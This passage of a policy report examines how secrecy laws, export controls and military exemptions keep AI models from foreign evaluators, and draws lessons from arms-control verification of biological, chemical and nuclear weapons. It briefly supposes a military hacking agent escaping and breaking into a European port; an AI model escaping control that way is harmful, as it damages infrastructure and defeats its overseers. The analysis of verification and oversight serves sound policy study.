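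A variant made by one agency could therefore spread widely within the government without any foreign tester knowing about it. The memorandum meanwhile directs intelligence agencies to prioritise studying foreign AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that once officials treat models as security capabilities, the usual expectations of debate, disclosure and oversight weaken.

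### The June suspension of foreign access

Classification does not normally cover commercial models, but export controls can. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a specific company needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models.

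The government worried that users could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5 and use it to find software vulnerabilities, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It then switched off both models for all customers. On 26 June it said the government would let it release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. The department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

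Foreign evaluators could not have used the models while the order applied to everyone outside the United States. Chatham House reported that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost that access within days because of the order. It says such restrictions also shut out foreign AI safety institutes, and argues that this weakens the evidence other countries need in a crisis.

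IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that in September Anthropic withheld the model from Britain's institute but gave it to comparable American organisations. The June order was no longer in force by then, and the White House's later request to hold back new models was not based on any published order either. An export control can stop foreign testing immediately, but lifting it does not require a company to resume.

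Ropes & Gray (2026) describe the June executive order as formally voluntary but note how much it builds around the NSA's classified benchmarks. A developer may find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" review if it knows the government can also issue an export order. No foreign tester, except perhaps the European Commission, has comparable leverage over that developer.

### China and Britain

China's law on state secrets covers matters of national security and interest that only a limited group may know for a limited time, including military activities, diplomacy and some science and technology. The criminal law punishes anyone who illegally gives such secrets to foreigners, in serious cases with life imprisonment. A 2021 data security law leaves rules for military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A Chinese laboratory would need the state's approval to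 show foreign evaluators a military variant of its model, and engineers who did so without approval would risk prosecution.

Chinese developers have binding disclosure duties mostly when they serve the public. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer text, images or other generated content to people in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can ask about the training data and how the model works. The measures do not apply to companies or research bodies that develop and use a model without offering it to the public.

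A military laboratory's model can fall outside the 2023 measures even without a special exemption for armed forces. A Chinese company that launches a chatbot must give information to its own government, which does not have to share it. The regulator publishes a list of registered services, but the list would not show whether an army has adapted one of the underlying models.

In Britain, no general law obliges developers to give the AI Security Institute access to their models. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials and government contractors to reveal defence information without authority if the disclosure is damaging. For intelligence officers, any unauthorised disclosure about their work is an offence, even if it causes no damage. Ministers can authorise a foreign test, but the public may not learn the result. Freedom of information law exempts everything that comes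 from the intelligence services and lets departments withhold material if releasing it could harm defence.

### One model from release to military variant

Suppose an American company trains a model called Linden with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the EU's threshold, and plans to sell it in Europe. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that Linden will cross that threshold. In the United States, it may ask the government whether Linden is a covered model and may offer the government access. In Britain, it may offer Linden to the institute.

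The EU duties continue after release for as long as the company sells the model in the EU. If the Commission demanded access to run its own tests while an American export order was in force, the company could not obey both without a licence. It might avoid the conflict by withdrawing Linden from the European market.

The Pentagon then copies Linden onto a classified network. The company must still meet its EU duties for the commercial model, and the test results also apply to the Pentagon's copy, which has the same weights. But the company does not have to tell the Commission about the Pentagon's missions. Next, the Pentagon trains its copy on secret documents, using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. EU disclosure duties do not cover this variant, and American law now forbids anyone to reveal its weights without authorization.

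Even without the military exclusion, the Pentagon would probably not take on a provider's duties, because it did so little additional training. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Linden, that threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over 30 times what the Pentagon used.

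The table compares what happens to Linden under American and European rules with what happens to a similar Chinese model in China. It covers disclosure to regulators and foreign testers, but not reports within a government.

| Stage | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for commercial release | Must notify the Commission above 10²⁵ FLOP | May seek a government review | Usually no duty before a public service |
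| Commercial release | Must evaluate, document and report serious incidents | May give the government early access | Must register services that could influence opinion |
| Armed forces use an unaltered copy | Duties continue for the commercial model, but not for military use | No duty to tell foreign testers | No duty to tell foreign testers |
| Armed forces train the copy on secrets | No duty for the exclusively military variant | May not disclose without authority | May not disclose without authority |

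If Linden's variant escaped and broke into a European port, EU cybersecurity law would probably require the port to report a serious incident to its national authority, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The AI Act would not require the Pentagon to report the incident. The authority might therefore receive a detailed account of the damage without any indication of who owned the agent.

### Reporting that a model exists

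Some reforms could narrow these gaps without opening military models to everyone. A state could report that a variant exists without disclosing what it can do. An entry in a confidential register might list the ministry responsible, the commercial model the variant was built from and a broad range for the added compute. It could also include a hash, the fingerprint used in confidential testing.

Such a register would make omitting a model a clear violation, which an informant or a spy could prove with a single document, but it would not help inspectors find a hidden model. An entry for Linden's variant would reveal little, since the Pentagon has already announced that it runs commercial models on classified networks. A country that had kept its whole programme secret would reveal more by registering a model.

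Some American programmes are so secret that officials may not even acknowledge them. The register would need either an exception for these programmes, which a state could abuse, or a change in the rules. Negotiators would also have to decide when a retrained model needs a new entry. The EU's one-third rule would miss nearly every military variant, while a rule that counted each change in the weights could produce hundreds of entries a year. A rule based on measured abilities would work better but would require regular tests.

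Oktenli suggests disclosures for open-weight developers that could also be useful here. Developers would publish hashes and repeatable evaluations, and the government would name the kinds of ability that concern it while keeping its benchmark secret. Governments could agree on those categories internationally. Each would then know, for example, that a variant able to attack power grids required an entry, without seeing another state's test for that ability.

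### Inspectors with security clearance

States could instead let a few security-cleared inspectors see secret models. Allies could do this under their existing agreements to protect one another's classified information. British evaluators might test an American variant in an American facility and take home only an agreed summary. This would require the US government's permission, but probably no new kind of law.

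The United States would not give a security clearance to an inspector chosen by China, which in turn would not trust one chosen by the United States. Each state could instead appoint its own cleared inspectors, from outside the ministry that owns the model, to certify to the other state that tests took place. American inspectors general and Britain's parliamentary intelligence committee already oversee secret work for domestic purposes. A rival would still have to believe the inspectors, so their certificates would be more useful alongside a confidential test than in place of one.

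### Narrower exemptions

Existing exemptions often remove a whole system or activity from a rule when only part of it is sensitive. An agreement could instead protect particular information, such as secret training data or the targets in a war plan, while keeping the duty to report and test the model. The AI Act goes some way towards this, because its exclusion applies only "in so far" as a system serves exclusively military purposes.

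A testing agreement could also require a state to justify each exemption to an independent reviewer, and let the exemption expire after a year unless the reviewer renewed it. The American memorandum limits exceptions in a similar way, though for a different purpose. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they may keep a necessary supplier for up to a year if they report the exception to the White House within 30 days. Under a similar rule for testing, a government could still mislead the reviewer, but it could no longer move a model into its defence ministry just before a test and keep it exempt indefinitely without explanation.

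Governments would find this reform harder to accept than a register, because someone outside the ministry would have to see enough of the model to judge the claim. States might therefore accept it first for commercial models that armed forces have barely changed, since the secret there is mostly how the forces use them.

### Protected channels for whistleblowers

Whistleblowers matter most for small secret projects, which inspectors are unlikely to find any other way. Current protections are weakest for these projects. The EU protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but its whistleblower directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. It does not authorise them to give state secrets to a foreign inspector.

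American intelligence employees can take urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees of Congress. These bodies may learn about a hidden model, but they have no duty to tell a treaty partner. Britain's Official Secrets Act gives officials who disclose secrets no public interest defence. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended adding one and creating an independent commissioner to investigate officials' concerns.

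A treaty could require each member state to let staff tell a named international officer that an undeclared model exists. They would not hand over weights, data or plans, which would limit the damage from a false or malicious report. The officer could then ask the state for an explanation without naming the source. A democracy might write this permission into its secrecy law and let courts enforce it. In a state where the courts answer to the ruling party, engineers would have little reason to trust such a promise, so reports could expose the more open state's violations more often than its rival's.

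## How earlier treaties coped with secret military programmes

A scientist exposed the largest known violation of an arms control treaty by breaking his country's secrecy laws. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a Soviet germ weapons programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning such weapons 14 years earlier.

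Other states have hidden chemical and nuclear weapons work from their treaty partners. Governments have also written rules that keep legitimate military secrets from inspectors. These cases are the best available evidence of how a testing agreement for military AI might fare, although an AI model differs from a germ or a warhead in important ways.

### Germ weapons behind civilian institutes

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but allows work on protection, such as vaccines. Britain's original draft would also have banned research and provided for verification. The United States and the Soviet Union dropped both provisions when they negotiated the final text, so members had no right to inspect one another.

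President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Soviet leaders decided at about the same time to build a new one around genetic engineering. Its main scientific advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted money for a field in which Soviet research had fallen behind. He supposedly complained that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The general who ran the older Soviet programme probably argued that the Americans had only moved their weapons work into universities and companies. When the Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

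Most of the Soviet biological weapons programme looked civilian. It had five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The others worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, which posed as a pharmaceutical enterprise.

Officials told most employees and the local population that an institute did civilian research, and about 15 percent of the work was civilian. They told other employees that the institute was developing defences. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew about the weapons. At one virus institute, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance. Many of the others probably guessed, and one veteran later ridiculed the idea that a trained scientist could have failed to understand what the work was for. But the security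 service, the KGB, controlled the documents that would have proved them right.

The KGB also told scientists that the United States was still making biological weapons. Until 1971, US agencies had used double agents to convince Moscow that they had kept a secret programme. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, this deception may have strengthened an existing Soviet suspicion, though historians have found no trace of it in the available Politburo papers.

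In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth and protested repeatedly, but the Biological Weapons Convention let them complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In May 1990, after Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States raised his evidence privately because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev. Officials from the weapons programme drafted the Soviet denial. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat, took it to the foreign ministry, where a deputy minister said he knew none of it was true. The public did not learn Pasechnik's name until 1994, as Zilinskas notes in an earlier article.

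Foreign experts first visited Soviet biological sites in 1991. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the country had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the weapons programme, defected later that year, and the American, British and Russian governments agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits confirmed much of what defectors had reported. Russian officials then demanded detailed rules in advance and access to American military medical laboratories abroad, and the visits stopped in 1994. Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to the visitors. Raymond Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg called the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" in 2012, and Russian officials have since gone back to claiming that the Soviet programme was defensive.

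### Why Washington rejected inspections in 2001

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator Donald Mahley announced that the United States would not support the draft, even with changes. He gave the reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001).

His main objection was that there were too many sites to inspect. The United States alone had thousands of facilities that could do relevant work, perhaps tens of thousands, and they often moved or changed. States would therefore declare only some of them, and inspectors would visit only some of those. To use invented figures, if a country had 10,000 relevant sites, declared 200 and received ten visits a year, inspectors would reach one site in a thousand each year. Most visits would also go to the countries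 with the most biotechnology, which were not the most likely to cheat.

Mahley denied that the chemical weapons treaty offered a model for biological weapons. The ingredients of nerve gas are toxic and corrosive, so the factories that make them are few and recognisable. Inspectors can list them all, and an unlisted factory is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be used for weapons work.

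He also faced a dilemma over biodefence, the protective work the convention allows. Making states declare all of it would reveal which attacks they could not stop, but letting them leave some out would allow a cheat to hide weapons work in the undeclared part. Companies also feared disclosure, since a production line's capacity can reveal a drug's expected sales.

The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft protocol (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). Before the rejection, the Arms Control Association had argued that the draft's confidentiality rules placed no undue burden on the United States. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation when the convention was negotiated, argued that the protocol was imperfect but would still make the country safer, speaking at the House hearing for which Mahley (2001) prepared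 *The Biological Weapons Convention*. Ward (2004), however, maintains in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed anyway because some states had wanted all along to weaken the convention.

Six weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. According to the Acronym Institute, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts, the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had reported. The factory made only harmless substitutes, and the bomblet had no fuse. Brugger (2001) explains in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that the agency built the factory to find out how easily others could build one and whether it would give off detectable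 signs.

At a Pentagon briefing that day, a reporter asked whether the United States had rejected the protocol partly to keep these projects secret. "Absolutely not," replied the spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, but she listed the information it would reveal about American biodefence among the protocol's faults. The transcript, U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), also records her view that the newspaper's disclosures had not harmed the programme. Officials may therefore have overestimated the harm from at least this much openness, though inspectors would have seen more than the newspaper printed.

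Lawyers disagreed about whether the projects were legal. The US government had reviewed them and found them defensive, but a former general counsel of the US arms control agency called that reading of the Biological Weapons Convention a "gross misrepresentation". One European official told Brugger that the projects would make it easier for other states to pass off their own work as biodefence. Allied governments said little in public, partly out of sympathy after the 11 September attacks.

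The same ambiguity would arise with AI, for instance if a ministry built a hacking agent to test its own networks.

### Managed access under the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, provides for inspections, unlike the biological treaty. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks declared military sites and private chemical plants. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

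The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any member can ask the OPCW, the body that implements the treaty, to inspect any place in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's council can stop a frivolous or abusive request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The host must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and let them inside within 108 hours of arrival. The inspectors can watch the exits while they wait for access.

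Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, so the host may limit what they see as long as it addresses their concern another way. Suppose a state suspects that a missile factory is filling warheads with nerve agent. The host may lock away papers, cover the guidance systems and switch off computers. It may let the inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening all of them. It can also insist that their instruments show only whether a sample contains banned chemicals, so they learn nothing about the missile's fuel. Britain rehearsed such visits at its own military sites before the treaty was complete and found that hosts could usually protect their secrets without defeating the inspection.

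The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* adds an exception that the treaty doesn't contain: the president may refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if he or she decides that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". If the owner of a site withholds consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first show a judge probable cause to suspect a violation. The president can also reject an individual inspector, and courts may not review that choice.

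A US president who refused a challenge inspection would probably violate the treaty while obeying American law. No president is publicly known to have done so. But other governments can cite that law when they want a similar exception, and a treaty partner cannot check whether the danger used to justify a refusal is real.

No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 28 years, so members have never fully tested the system. A government that asks for one may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the government has helped clear a rival it still suspects, and the rival may demand an inspection in return.

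Some states have nevertheless cheated on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW staff later found traces of agents that Syria had not declared, and investigators blamed Syrian forces for further attacks. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW suspected that the programme had used more than 100 sites, far more than he had declared. In 2011, Libya's new government disclosed chemical shells that Muammar Gaddafi had not declared.

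Russia finished destroying its declared stock of 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility. In these cases the evidence came from victims, chemical traces or a change of government. The treaty eliminated large stocks but did not show that none remained.

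### Submarine fuel and the limits of nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps and checks accounts of their nuclear material. The treaty still allows some military uses of that material, such as fuelling submarines with enriched uranium.

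Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, lets a state take uranium out of safeguards for a military use that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows. The state must promise not to make weapons from the uranium, must keep the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition, and must return it to safeguards when the military use ends. The IAEA does not approve the military activity or learn classified details of it.

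Outside experts estimate that the reactor of a modern American attack submarine contains about half a tonne of highly enriched uranium. For safeguards purposes, the IAEA assumes that a bomb could require as little as 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope, so one reactor holds enough for nearly 20 bombs.

By the end of 2025 no state had used the clause. Canada considered nuclear submarines in the 1980s but gave up the plan. Australia and Brazil have been negotiating arrangements with the IAEA. Australia intends to buy nuclear submarines from the United States and Britain, and Brazil is building its own. Australia points out that it will receive sealed reactors and will not enrich uranium. Critics answer that a less trustworthy state could cite the precedent and keep bomb material out of inspectors' reach for decades.

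The United States does not have to accept safeguards because it is one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It voluntarily offered its civilian facilities for inspection under an agreement that took effect in 1980, and accepted wider access under a second agreement in 2009. Both agreements exclude activities of "direct national security significance", and the United States decides which activities qualify. The arrangement reassured countries such as West Germany that their industries would not carry the burden of inspection alone, but it does not reveal how many warheads the United States has.

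Several states hid nuclear work while the IAEA was inspecting their declared sites, or misstated what they had done there:

| State | What it hid | How others found out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Several uranium enrichment projects, some of them next to buildings that inspectors visited | Searches after its defeat in the 1991 war, helped by a defector and uranium traces | Inspectors dismantled the programme, and in 1997 the IAEA gained stronger tools for finding undeclared work |
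| North Korea | How much plutonium it had separated | Laboratory analysis in 1992 contradicted its declaration | It refused a special inspection, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iran | An enrichment plant at Natanz | An exiled opposition group announced it in 2002 | Years of inspections and sanctions, then the 2015 deal |
| Libya | Enrichment equipment from a smuggling network | Western intelligence and a seized shipment in 2003 | It gave up the programme |

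In Iraq, the inspectors had checked declared material, as the rules then required. In North Korea, routine inspection itself exposed the lie, because plutonium carries a chemical record of when it was separated, but the discovery did not stop the country from building a bomb.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear safeguards apply to material, not weapons. To verify cuts in warheads, inspectors would need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Plutonium gives off radiation that shows which isotopes are present, but measuring it in detail would also reveal design secrets.

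Since the 1990s scientists have developed information barriers, which let inspectors check nuclear material in a container without seeing the measurements. A detector measures the radiation and passes the data to a shielded computer, which compares them with limits that both sides have agreed. It might check that the container holds plutonium, that the plutonium is weapons-grade, and that there is more than 500 grams of it. The computer then shows a green or red light and erases the measurements. In August 2000 American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian officials at Los Alamos, using a plutonium component from a weapon.

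Both sides also have to trust the measuring device. The host fears that it contains a hidden recorder, and the inspector fears that it will show a pass whatever it measures. One remedy is for the host to supply several identical units, so that the inspector can pick one at random for the measurement and take another apart. Britain and Norway began developing a deliberately simple device together in 2007, partly to see whether a country without nuclear weapons could trust it.

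In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method of checking warheads that never records their secret design. Inspectors shine neutrons through a warhead onto detectors that the host has already loaded with a secret starting count. If a genuine warhead lets 700 neutrons through to a certain detector, the host loads that detector with 300, so the final count is 1,000. Every other detector also ends at 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the shape of the warhead. A fake that let 800 neutrons through to the same detector would produce a count of 1,100.

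A host could try to load the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors to use on the suspect item and which to use on a warhead known to be real. A host that cheats this way has a one in two chance of passing each round, and less than a one in a thousand chance of passing ten rounds. Researchers have tried the method on metal cubes.

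Information barriers resemble the confidential tests proposed for AI, and their history is discouraging. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied how to verify weapons material using these barriers and judged it feasible, but no treaty has yet used them to confirm that warheads are real. Under New START, the last American-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors instead counted warheads under covers that the host had put on. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, not because the counting had failed.

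### Two explosions in 1988

Rivals have opened some of their most secret sites to settle a narrow question. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty remained unratified for years because the two sides disagreed about how to measure the explosions.

American scientists estimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests from their seismic waves, and some tests seemed to exceed the treaty limit. But the waves travel differently under Kazakhstan, where the Soviets tested, than under Nevada, where the Americans had calibrated their methods, so a legal Soviet test could look like a violation.

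In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva and proposed to settle the matter by experiment, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each country would explode a bomb at its own test site while the other measured the explosion from close by. The Americans favoured CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and electrical pulses measure how fast the cable shortens, which is faster for a bigger explosion.

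The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second was at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The same centre's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* records that the US Air Force prepared 130,000 pounds (about 59 tonnes) of equipment for shipment for the second. The White House claimed afterwards, in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), that CORRTEX had proved effective and non-intrusive, and that Moscow should now accept its routine use. The White House had an interest in that conclusion because it preferred CORRTEX.

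Two years later the governments agreed on a protocol that allowed such measurements, and the treaty took effect in December 1990. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the wider talks produced new verification procedures and changed American attitudes to Soviet compliance. The experiment also gave scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories their first chance to work together. But the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so the Americans never used their new rights to measure a Soviet explosion.

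The experiment was possible because knowing the power of one explosion reveals much less than knowing the design of the bomb, each side gave the same access it received, and both had already accepted the limit. A comparable AI experiment might let American and Chinese evaluators work side by side, using agreed tools to measure the hacking ability of one model from each country. They would learn whether their methods give the same answer before anything depended on it.

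### What changes when the secret is a model

Nuclear accounting works because uranium cannot be in two places, so if 25 kilograms are missing from a store, someone has moved them. Copying a model leaves the original where it was, so inspectors can't use the same method to detect that its weights have been taken. The submarine clause would also be much less effective for models, because a ministry could return a model to safeguards and keep a copy, which a navy can't do with uranium. Similar accounting might still work for chips, though mainly for the large numbers needed to train a new frontier model.

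The destruction of an AI model is just as hard to verify. OPCW inspectors watched member states burn or neutralise their nerve agents, but deleting a model in front of inspectors proves only that one copy is gone.

Models also change faster than treaties. The biological talks lasted six and a half years without a result, and the nuclear test limit did not take effect for 16 years. A warhead design may stay in service for decades, so one reference measurement remains useful, but an AI developer may replace its best model several times in a few years. An agreement on AI would therefore have to fix the procedure for choosing tests and let a technical body set the tests and revise them every few months.

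Physical traces exposed much of the cheating in the earlier cases. Laboratory analysis revealed the history of plutonium, and samples that inspectors took in Syria contained agents that the government had not listed. A host has 108 hours before a chemical inspection, which may not be enough to clean a building completely but would be more than enough to wipe a server. A challenge inspection could still find the 160,000 chips at a large secret training site, because nobody could remove them in that time.

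Mahley's contrast between chemistry and biology therefore applies within AI. Training a new frontier model needs sites like those that produce nerve gas ingredients, while adapting an existing model needs sites like those used for germ work. Inspections modelled on those for chemical weapons might suit training but would mostly miss adaptation.

Accidents can partly expose a secret programme because they leave evidence outside it. Anthrax that leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk made people nearby ill, and an AI hacking agent that escapes leaves records on the computers it enters. States could give an international team the right to examine those records, as the OPCW examines samples after a chemical attack. The team would not need to search the military network the agent came from, but without that search it might struggle to prove who owned the agent.

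Private ownership can both help and hinder inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that companies can accept international inspection, and the American chemical industry supported its ratification. Companies also employ many people without security clearances, who may be freer to talk than the staff of a Soviet institute. But commercial work can also hide military work. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to check some 7,000 German factories for arms production, and many of the machines could make either civilian or military goods. Rheinmetall disguised its artillery production as railway work, as Vaynman and Volpe recount in the appendix to their study. With AI, the commercial and military products may be the same model.

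### Opposite conclusions from the same history

Experts draw different lessons from these cases. Mahley's reasoning implies the strictest standard, that a government should refuse any agreement that provides no way to detect violations. Some sceptics take a similar view of AI because it is a general-purpose technology developed by civilian companies. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, partly agree. They consider a ban on all military AI infeasible but think states could restrict particular uses.

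Scharre and Lamberth also judge success more generously. They note that few agreements have had no violations, and they count the bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful despite the cheating. They consider an agreement to have worked if it restrains most states or lasts for a useful period. That standard is fair for a weapon that many countries might otherwise acquire, but it is less reassuring for frontier models, because only a few states matter and a single cheat could be the rival that the agreement was meant to restrain. The small number also has an advantage, since they find that agreements are easier to reach when they need fewer members.

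Other authors take this history as a reason to build verification on a much larger scale. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Their proposal centres on verification because the parties do not trust each other. Amodo cites the 1988 experiment and Project Vela, the American effort to detect nuclear tests, as evidence that scientists can create methods that once seemed out of reach. But both efforts measured explosions, which release enormous energy. Biological weapons control, where nobody has found an equivalent of the seismometer, is a better precedent for checking a hidden variant of a model.

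However, the biological case does not show that refusing inspections makes a state safer. Mahley promised new ideas in 2001, but some 25 years later the convention has no inspectors, and foreign governments still cannot see inside Russia's military laboratories. The protocol might have missed a secret programme there, but it would have given members a regular occasion to ask for visits and notice who refused.

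The case for flexible exemptions has a similar weakness. Managed access lets a host country cover an object but requires it to answer the inspectors' question some other way. The American national security clause removes that requirement. An exemption that protected a military model's secrets but still let evaluators test it would work like managed access. If the agreement instead let each government withdraw any model it called sensitive, governments would probably begin by withdrawing the models most worth testing.
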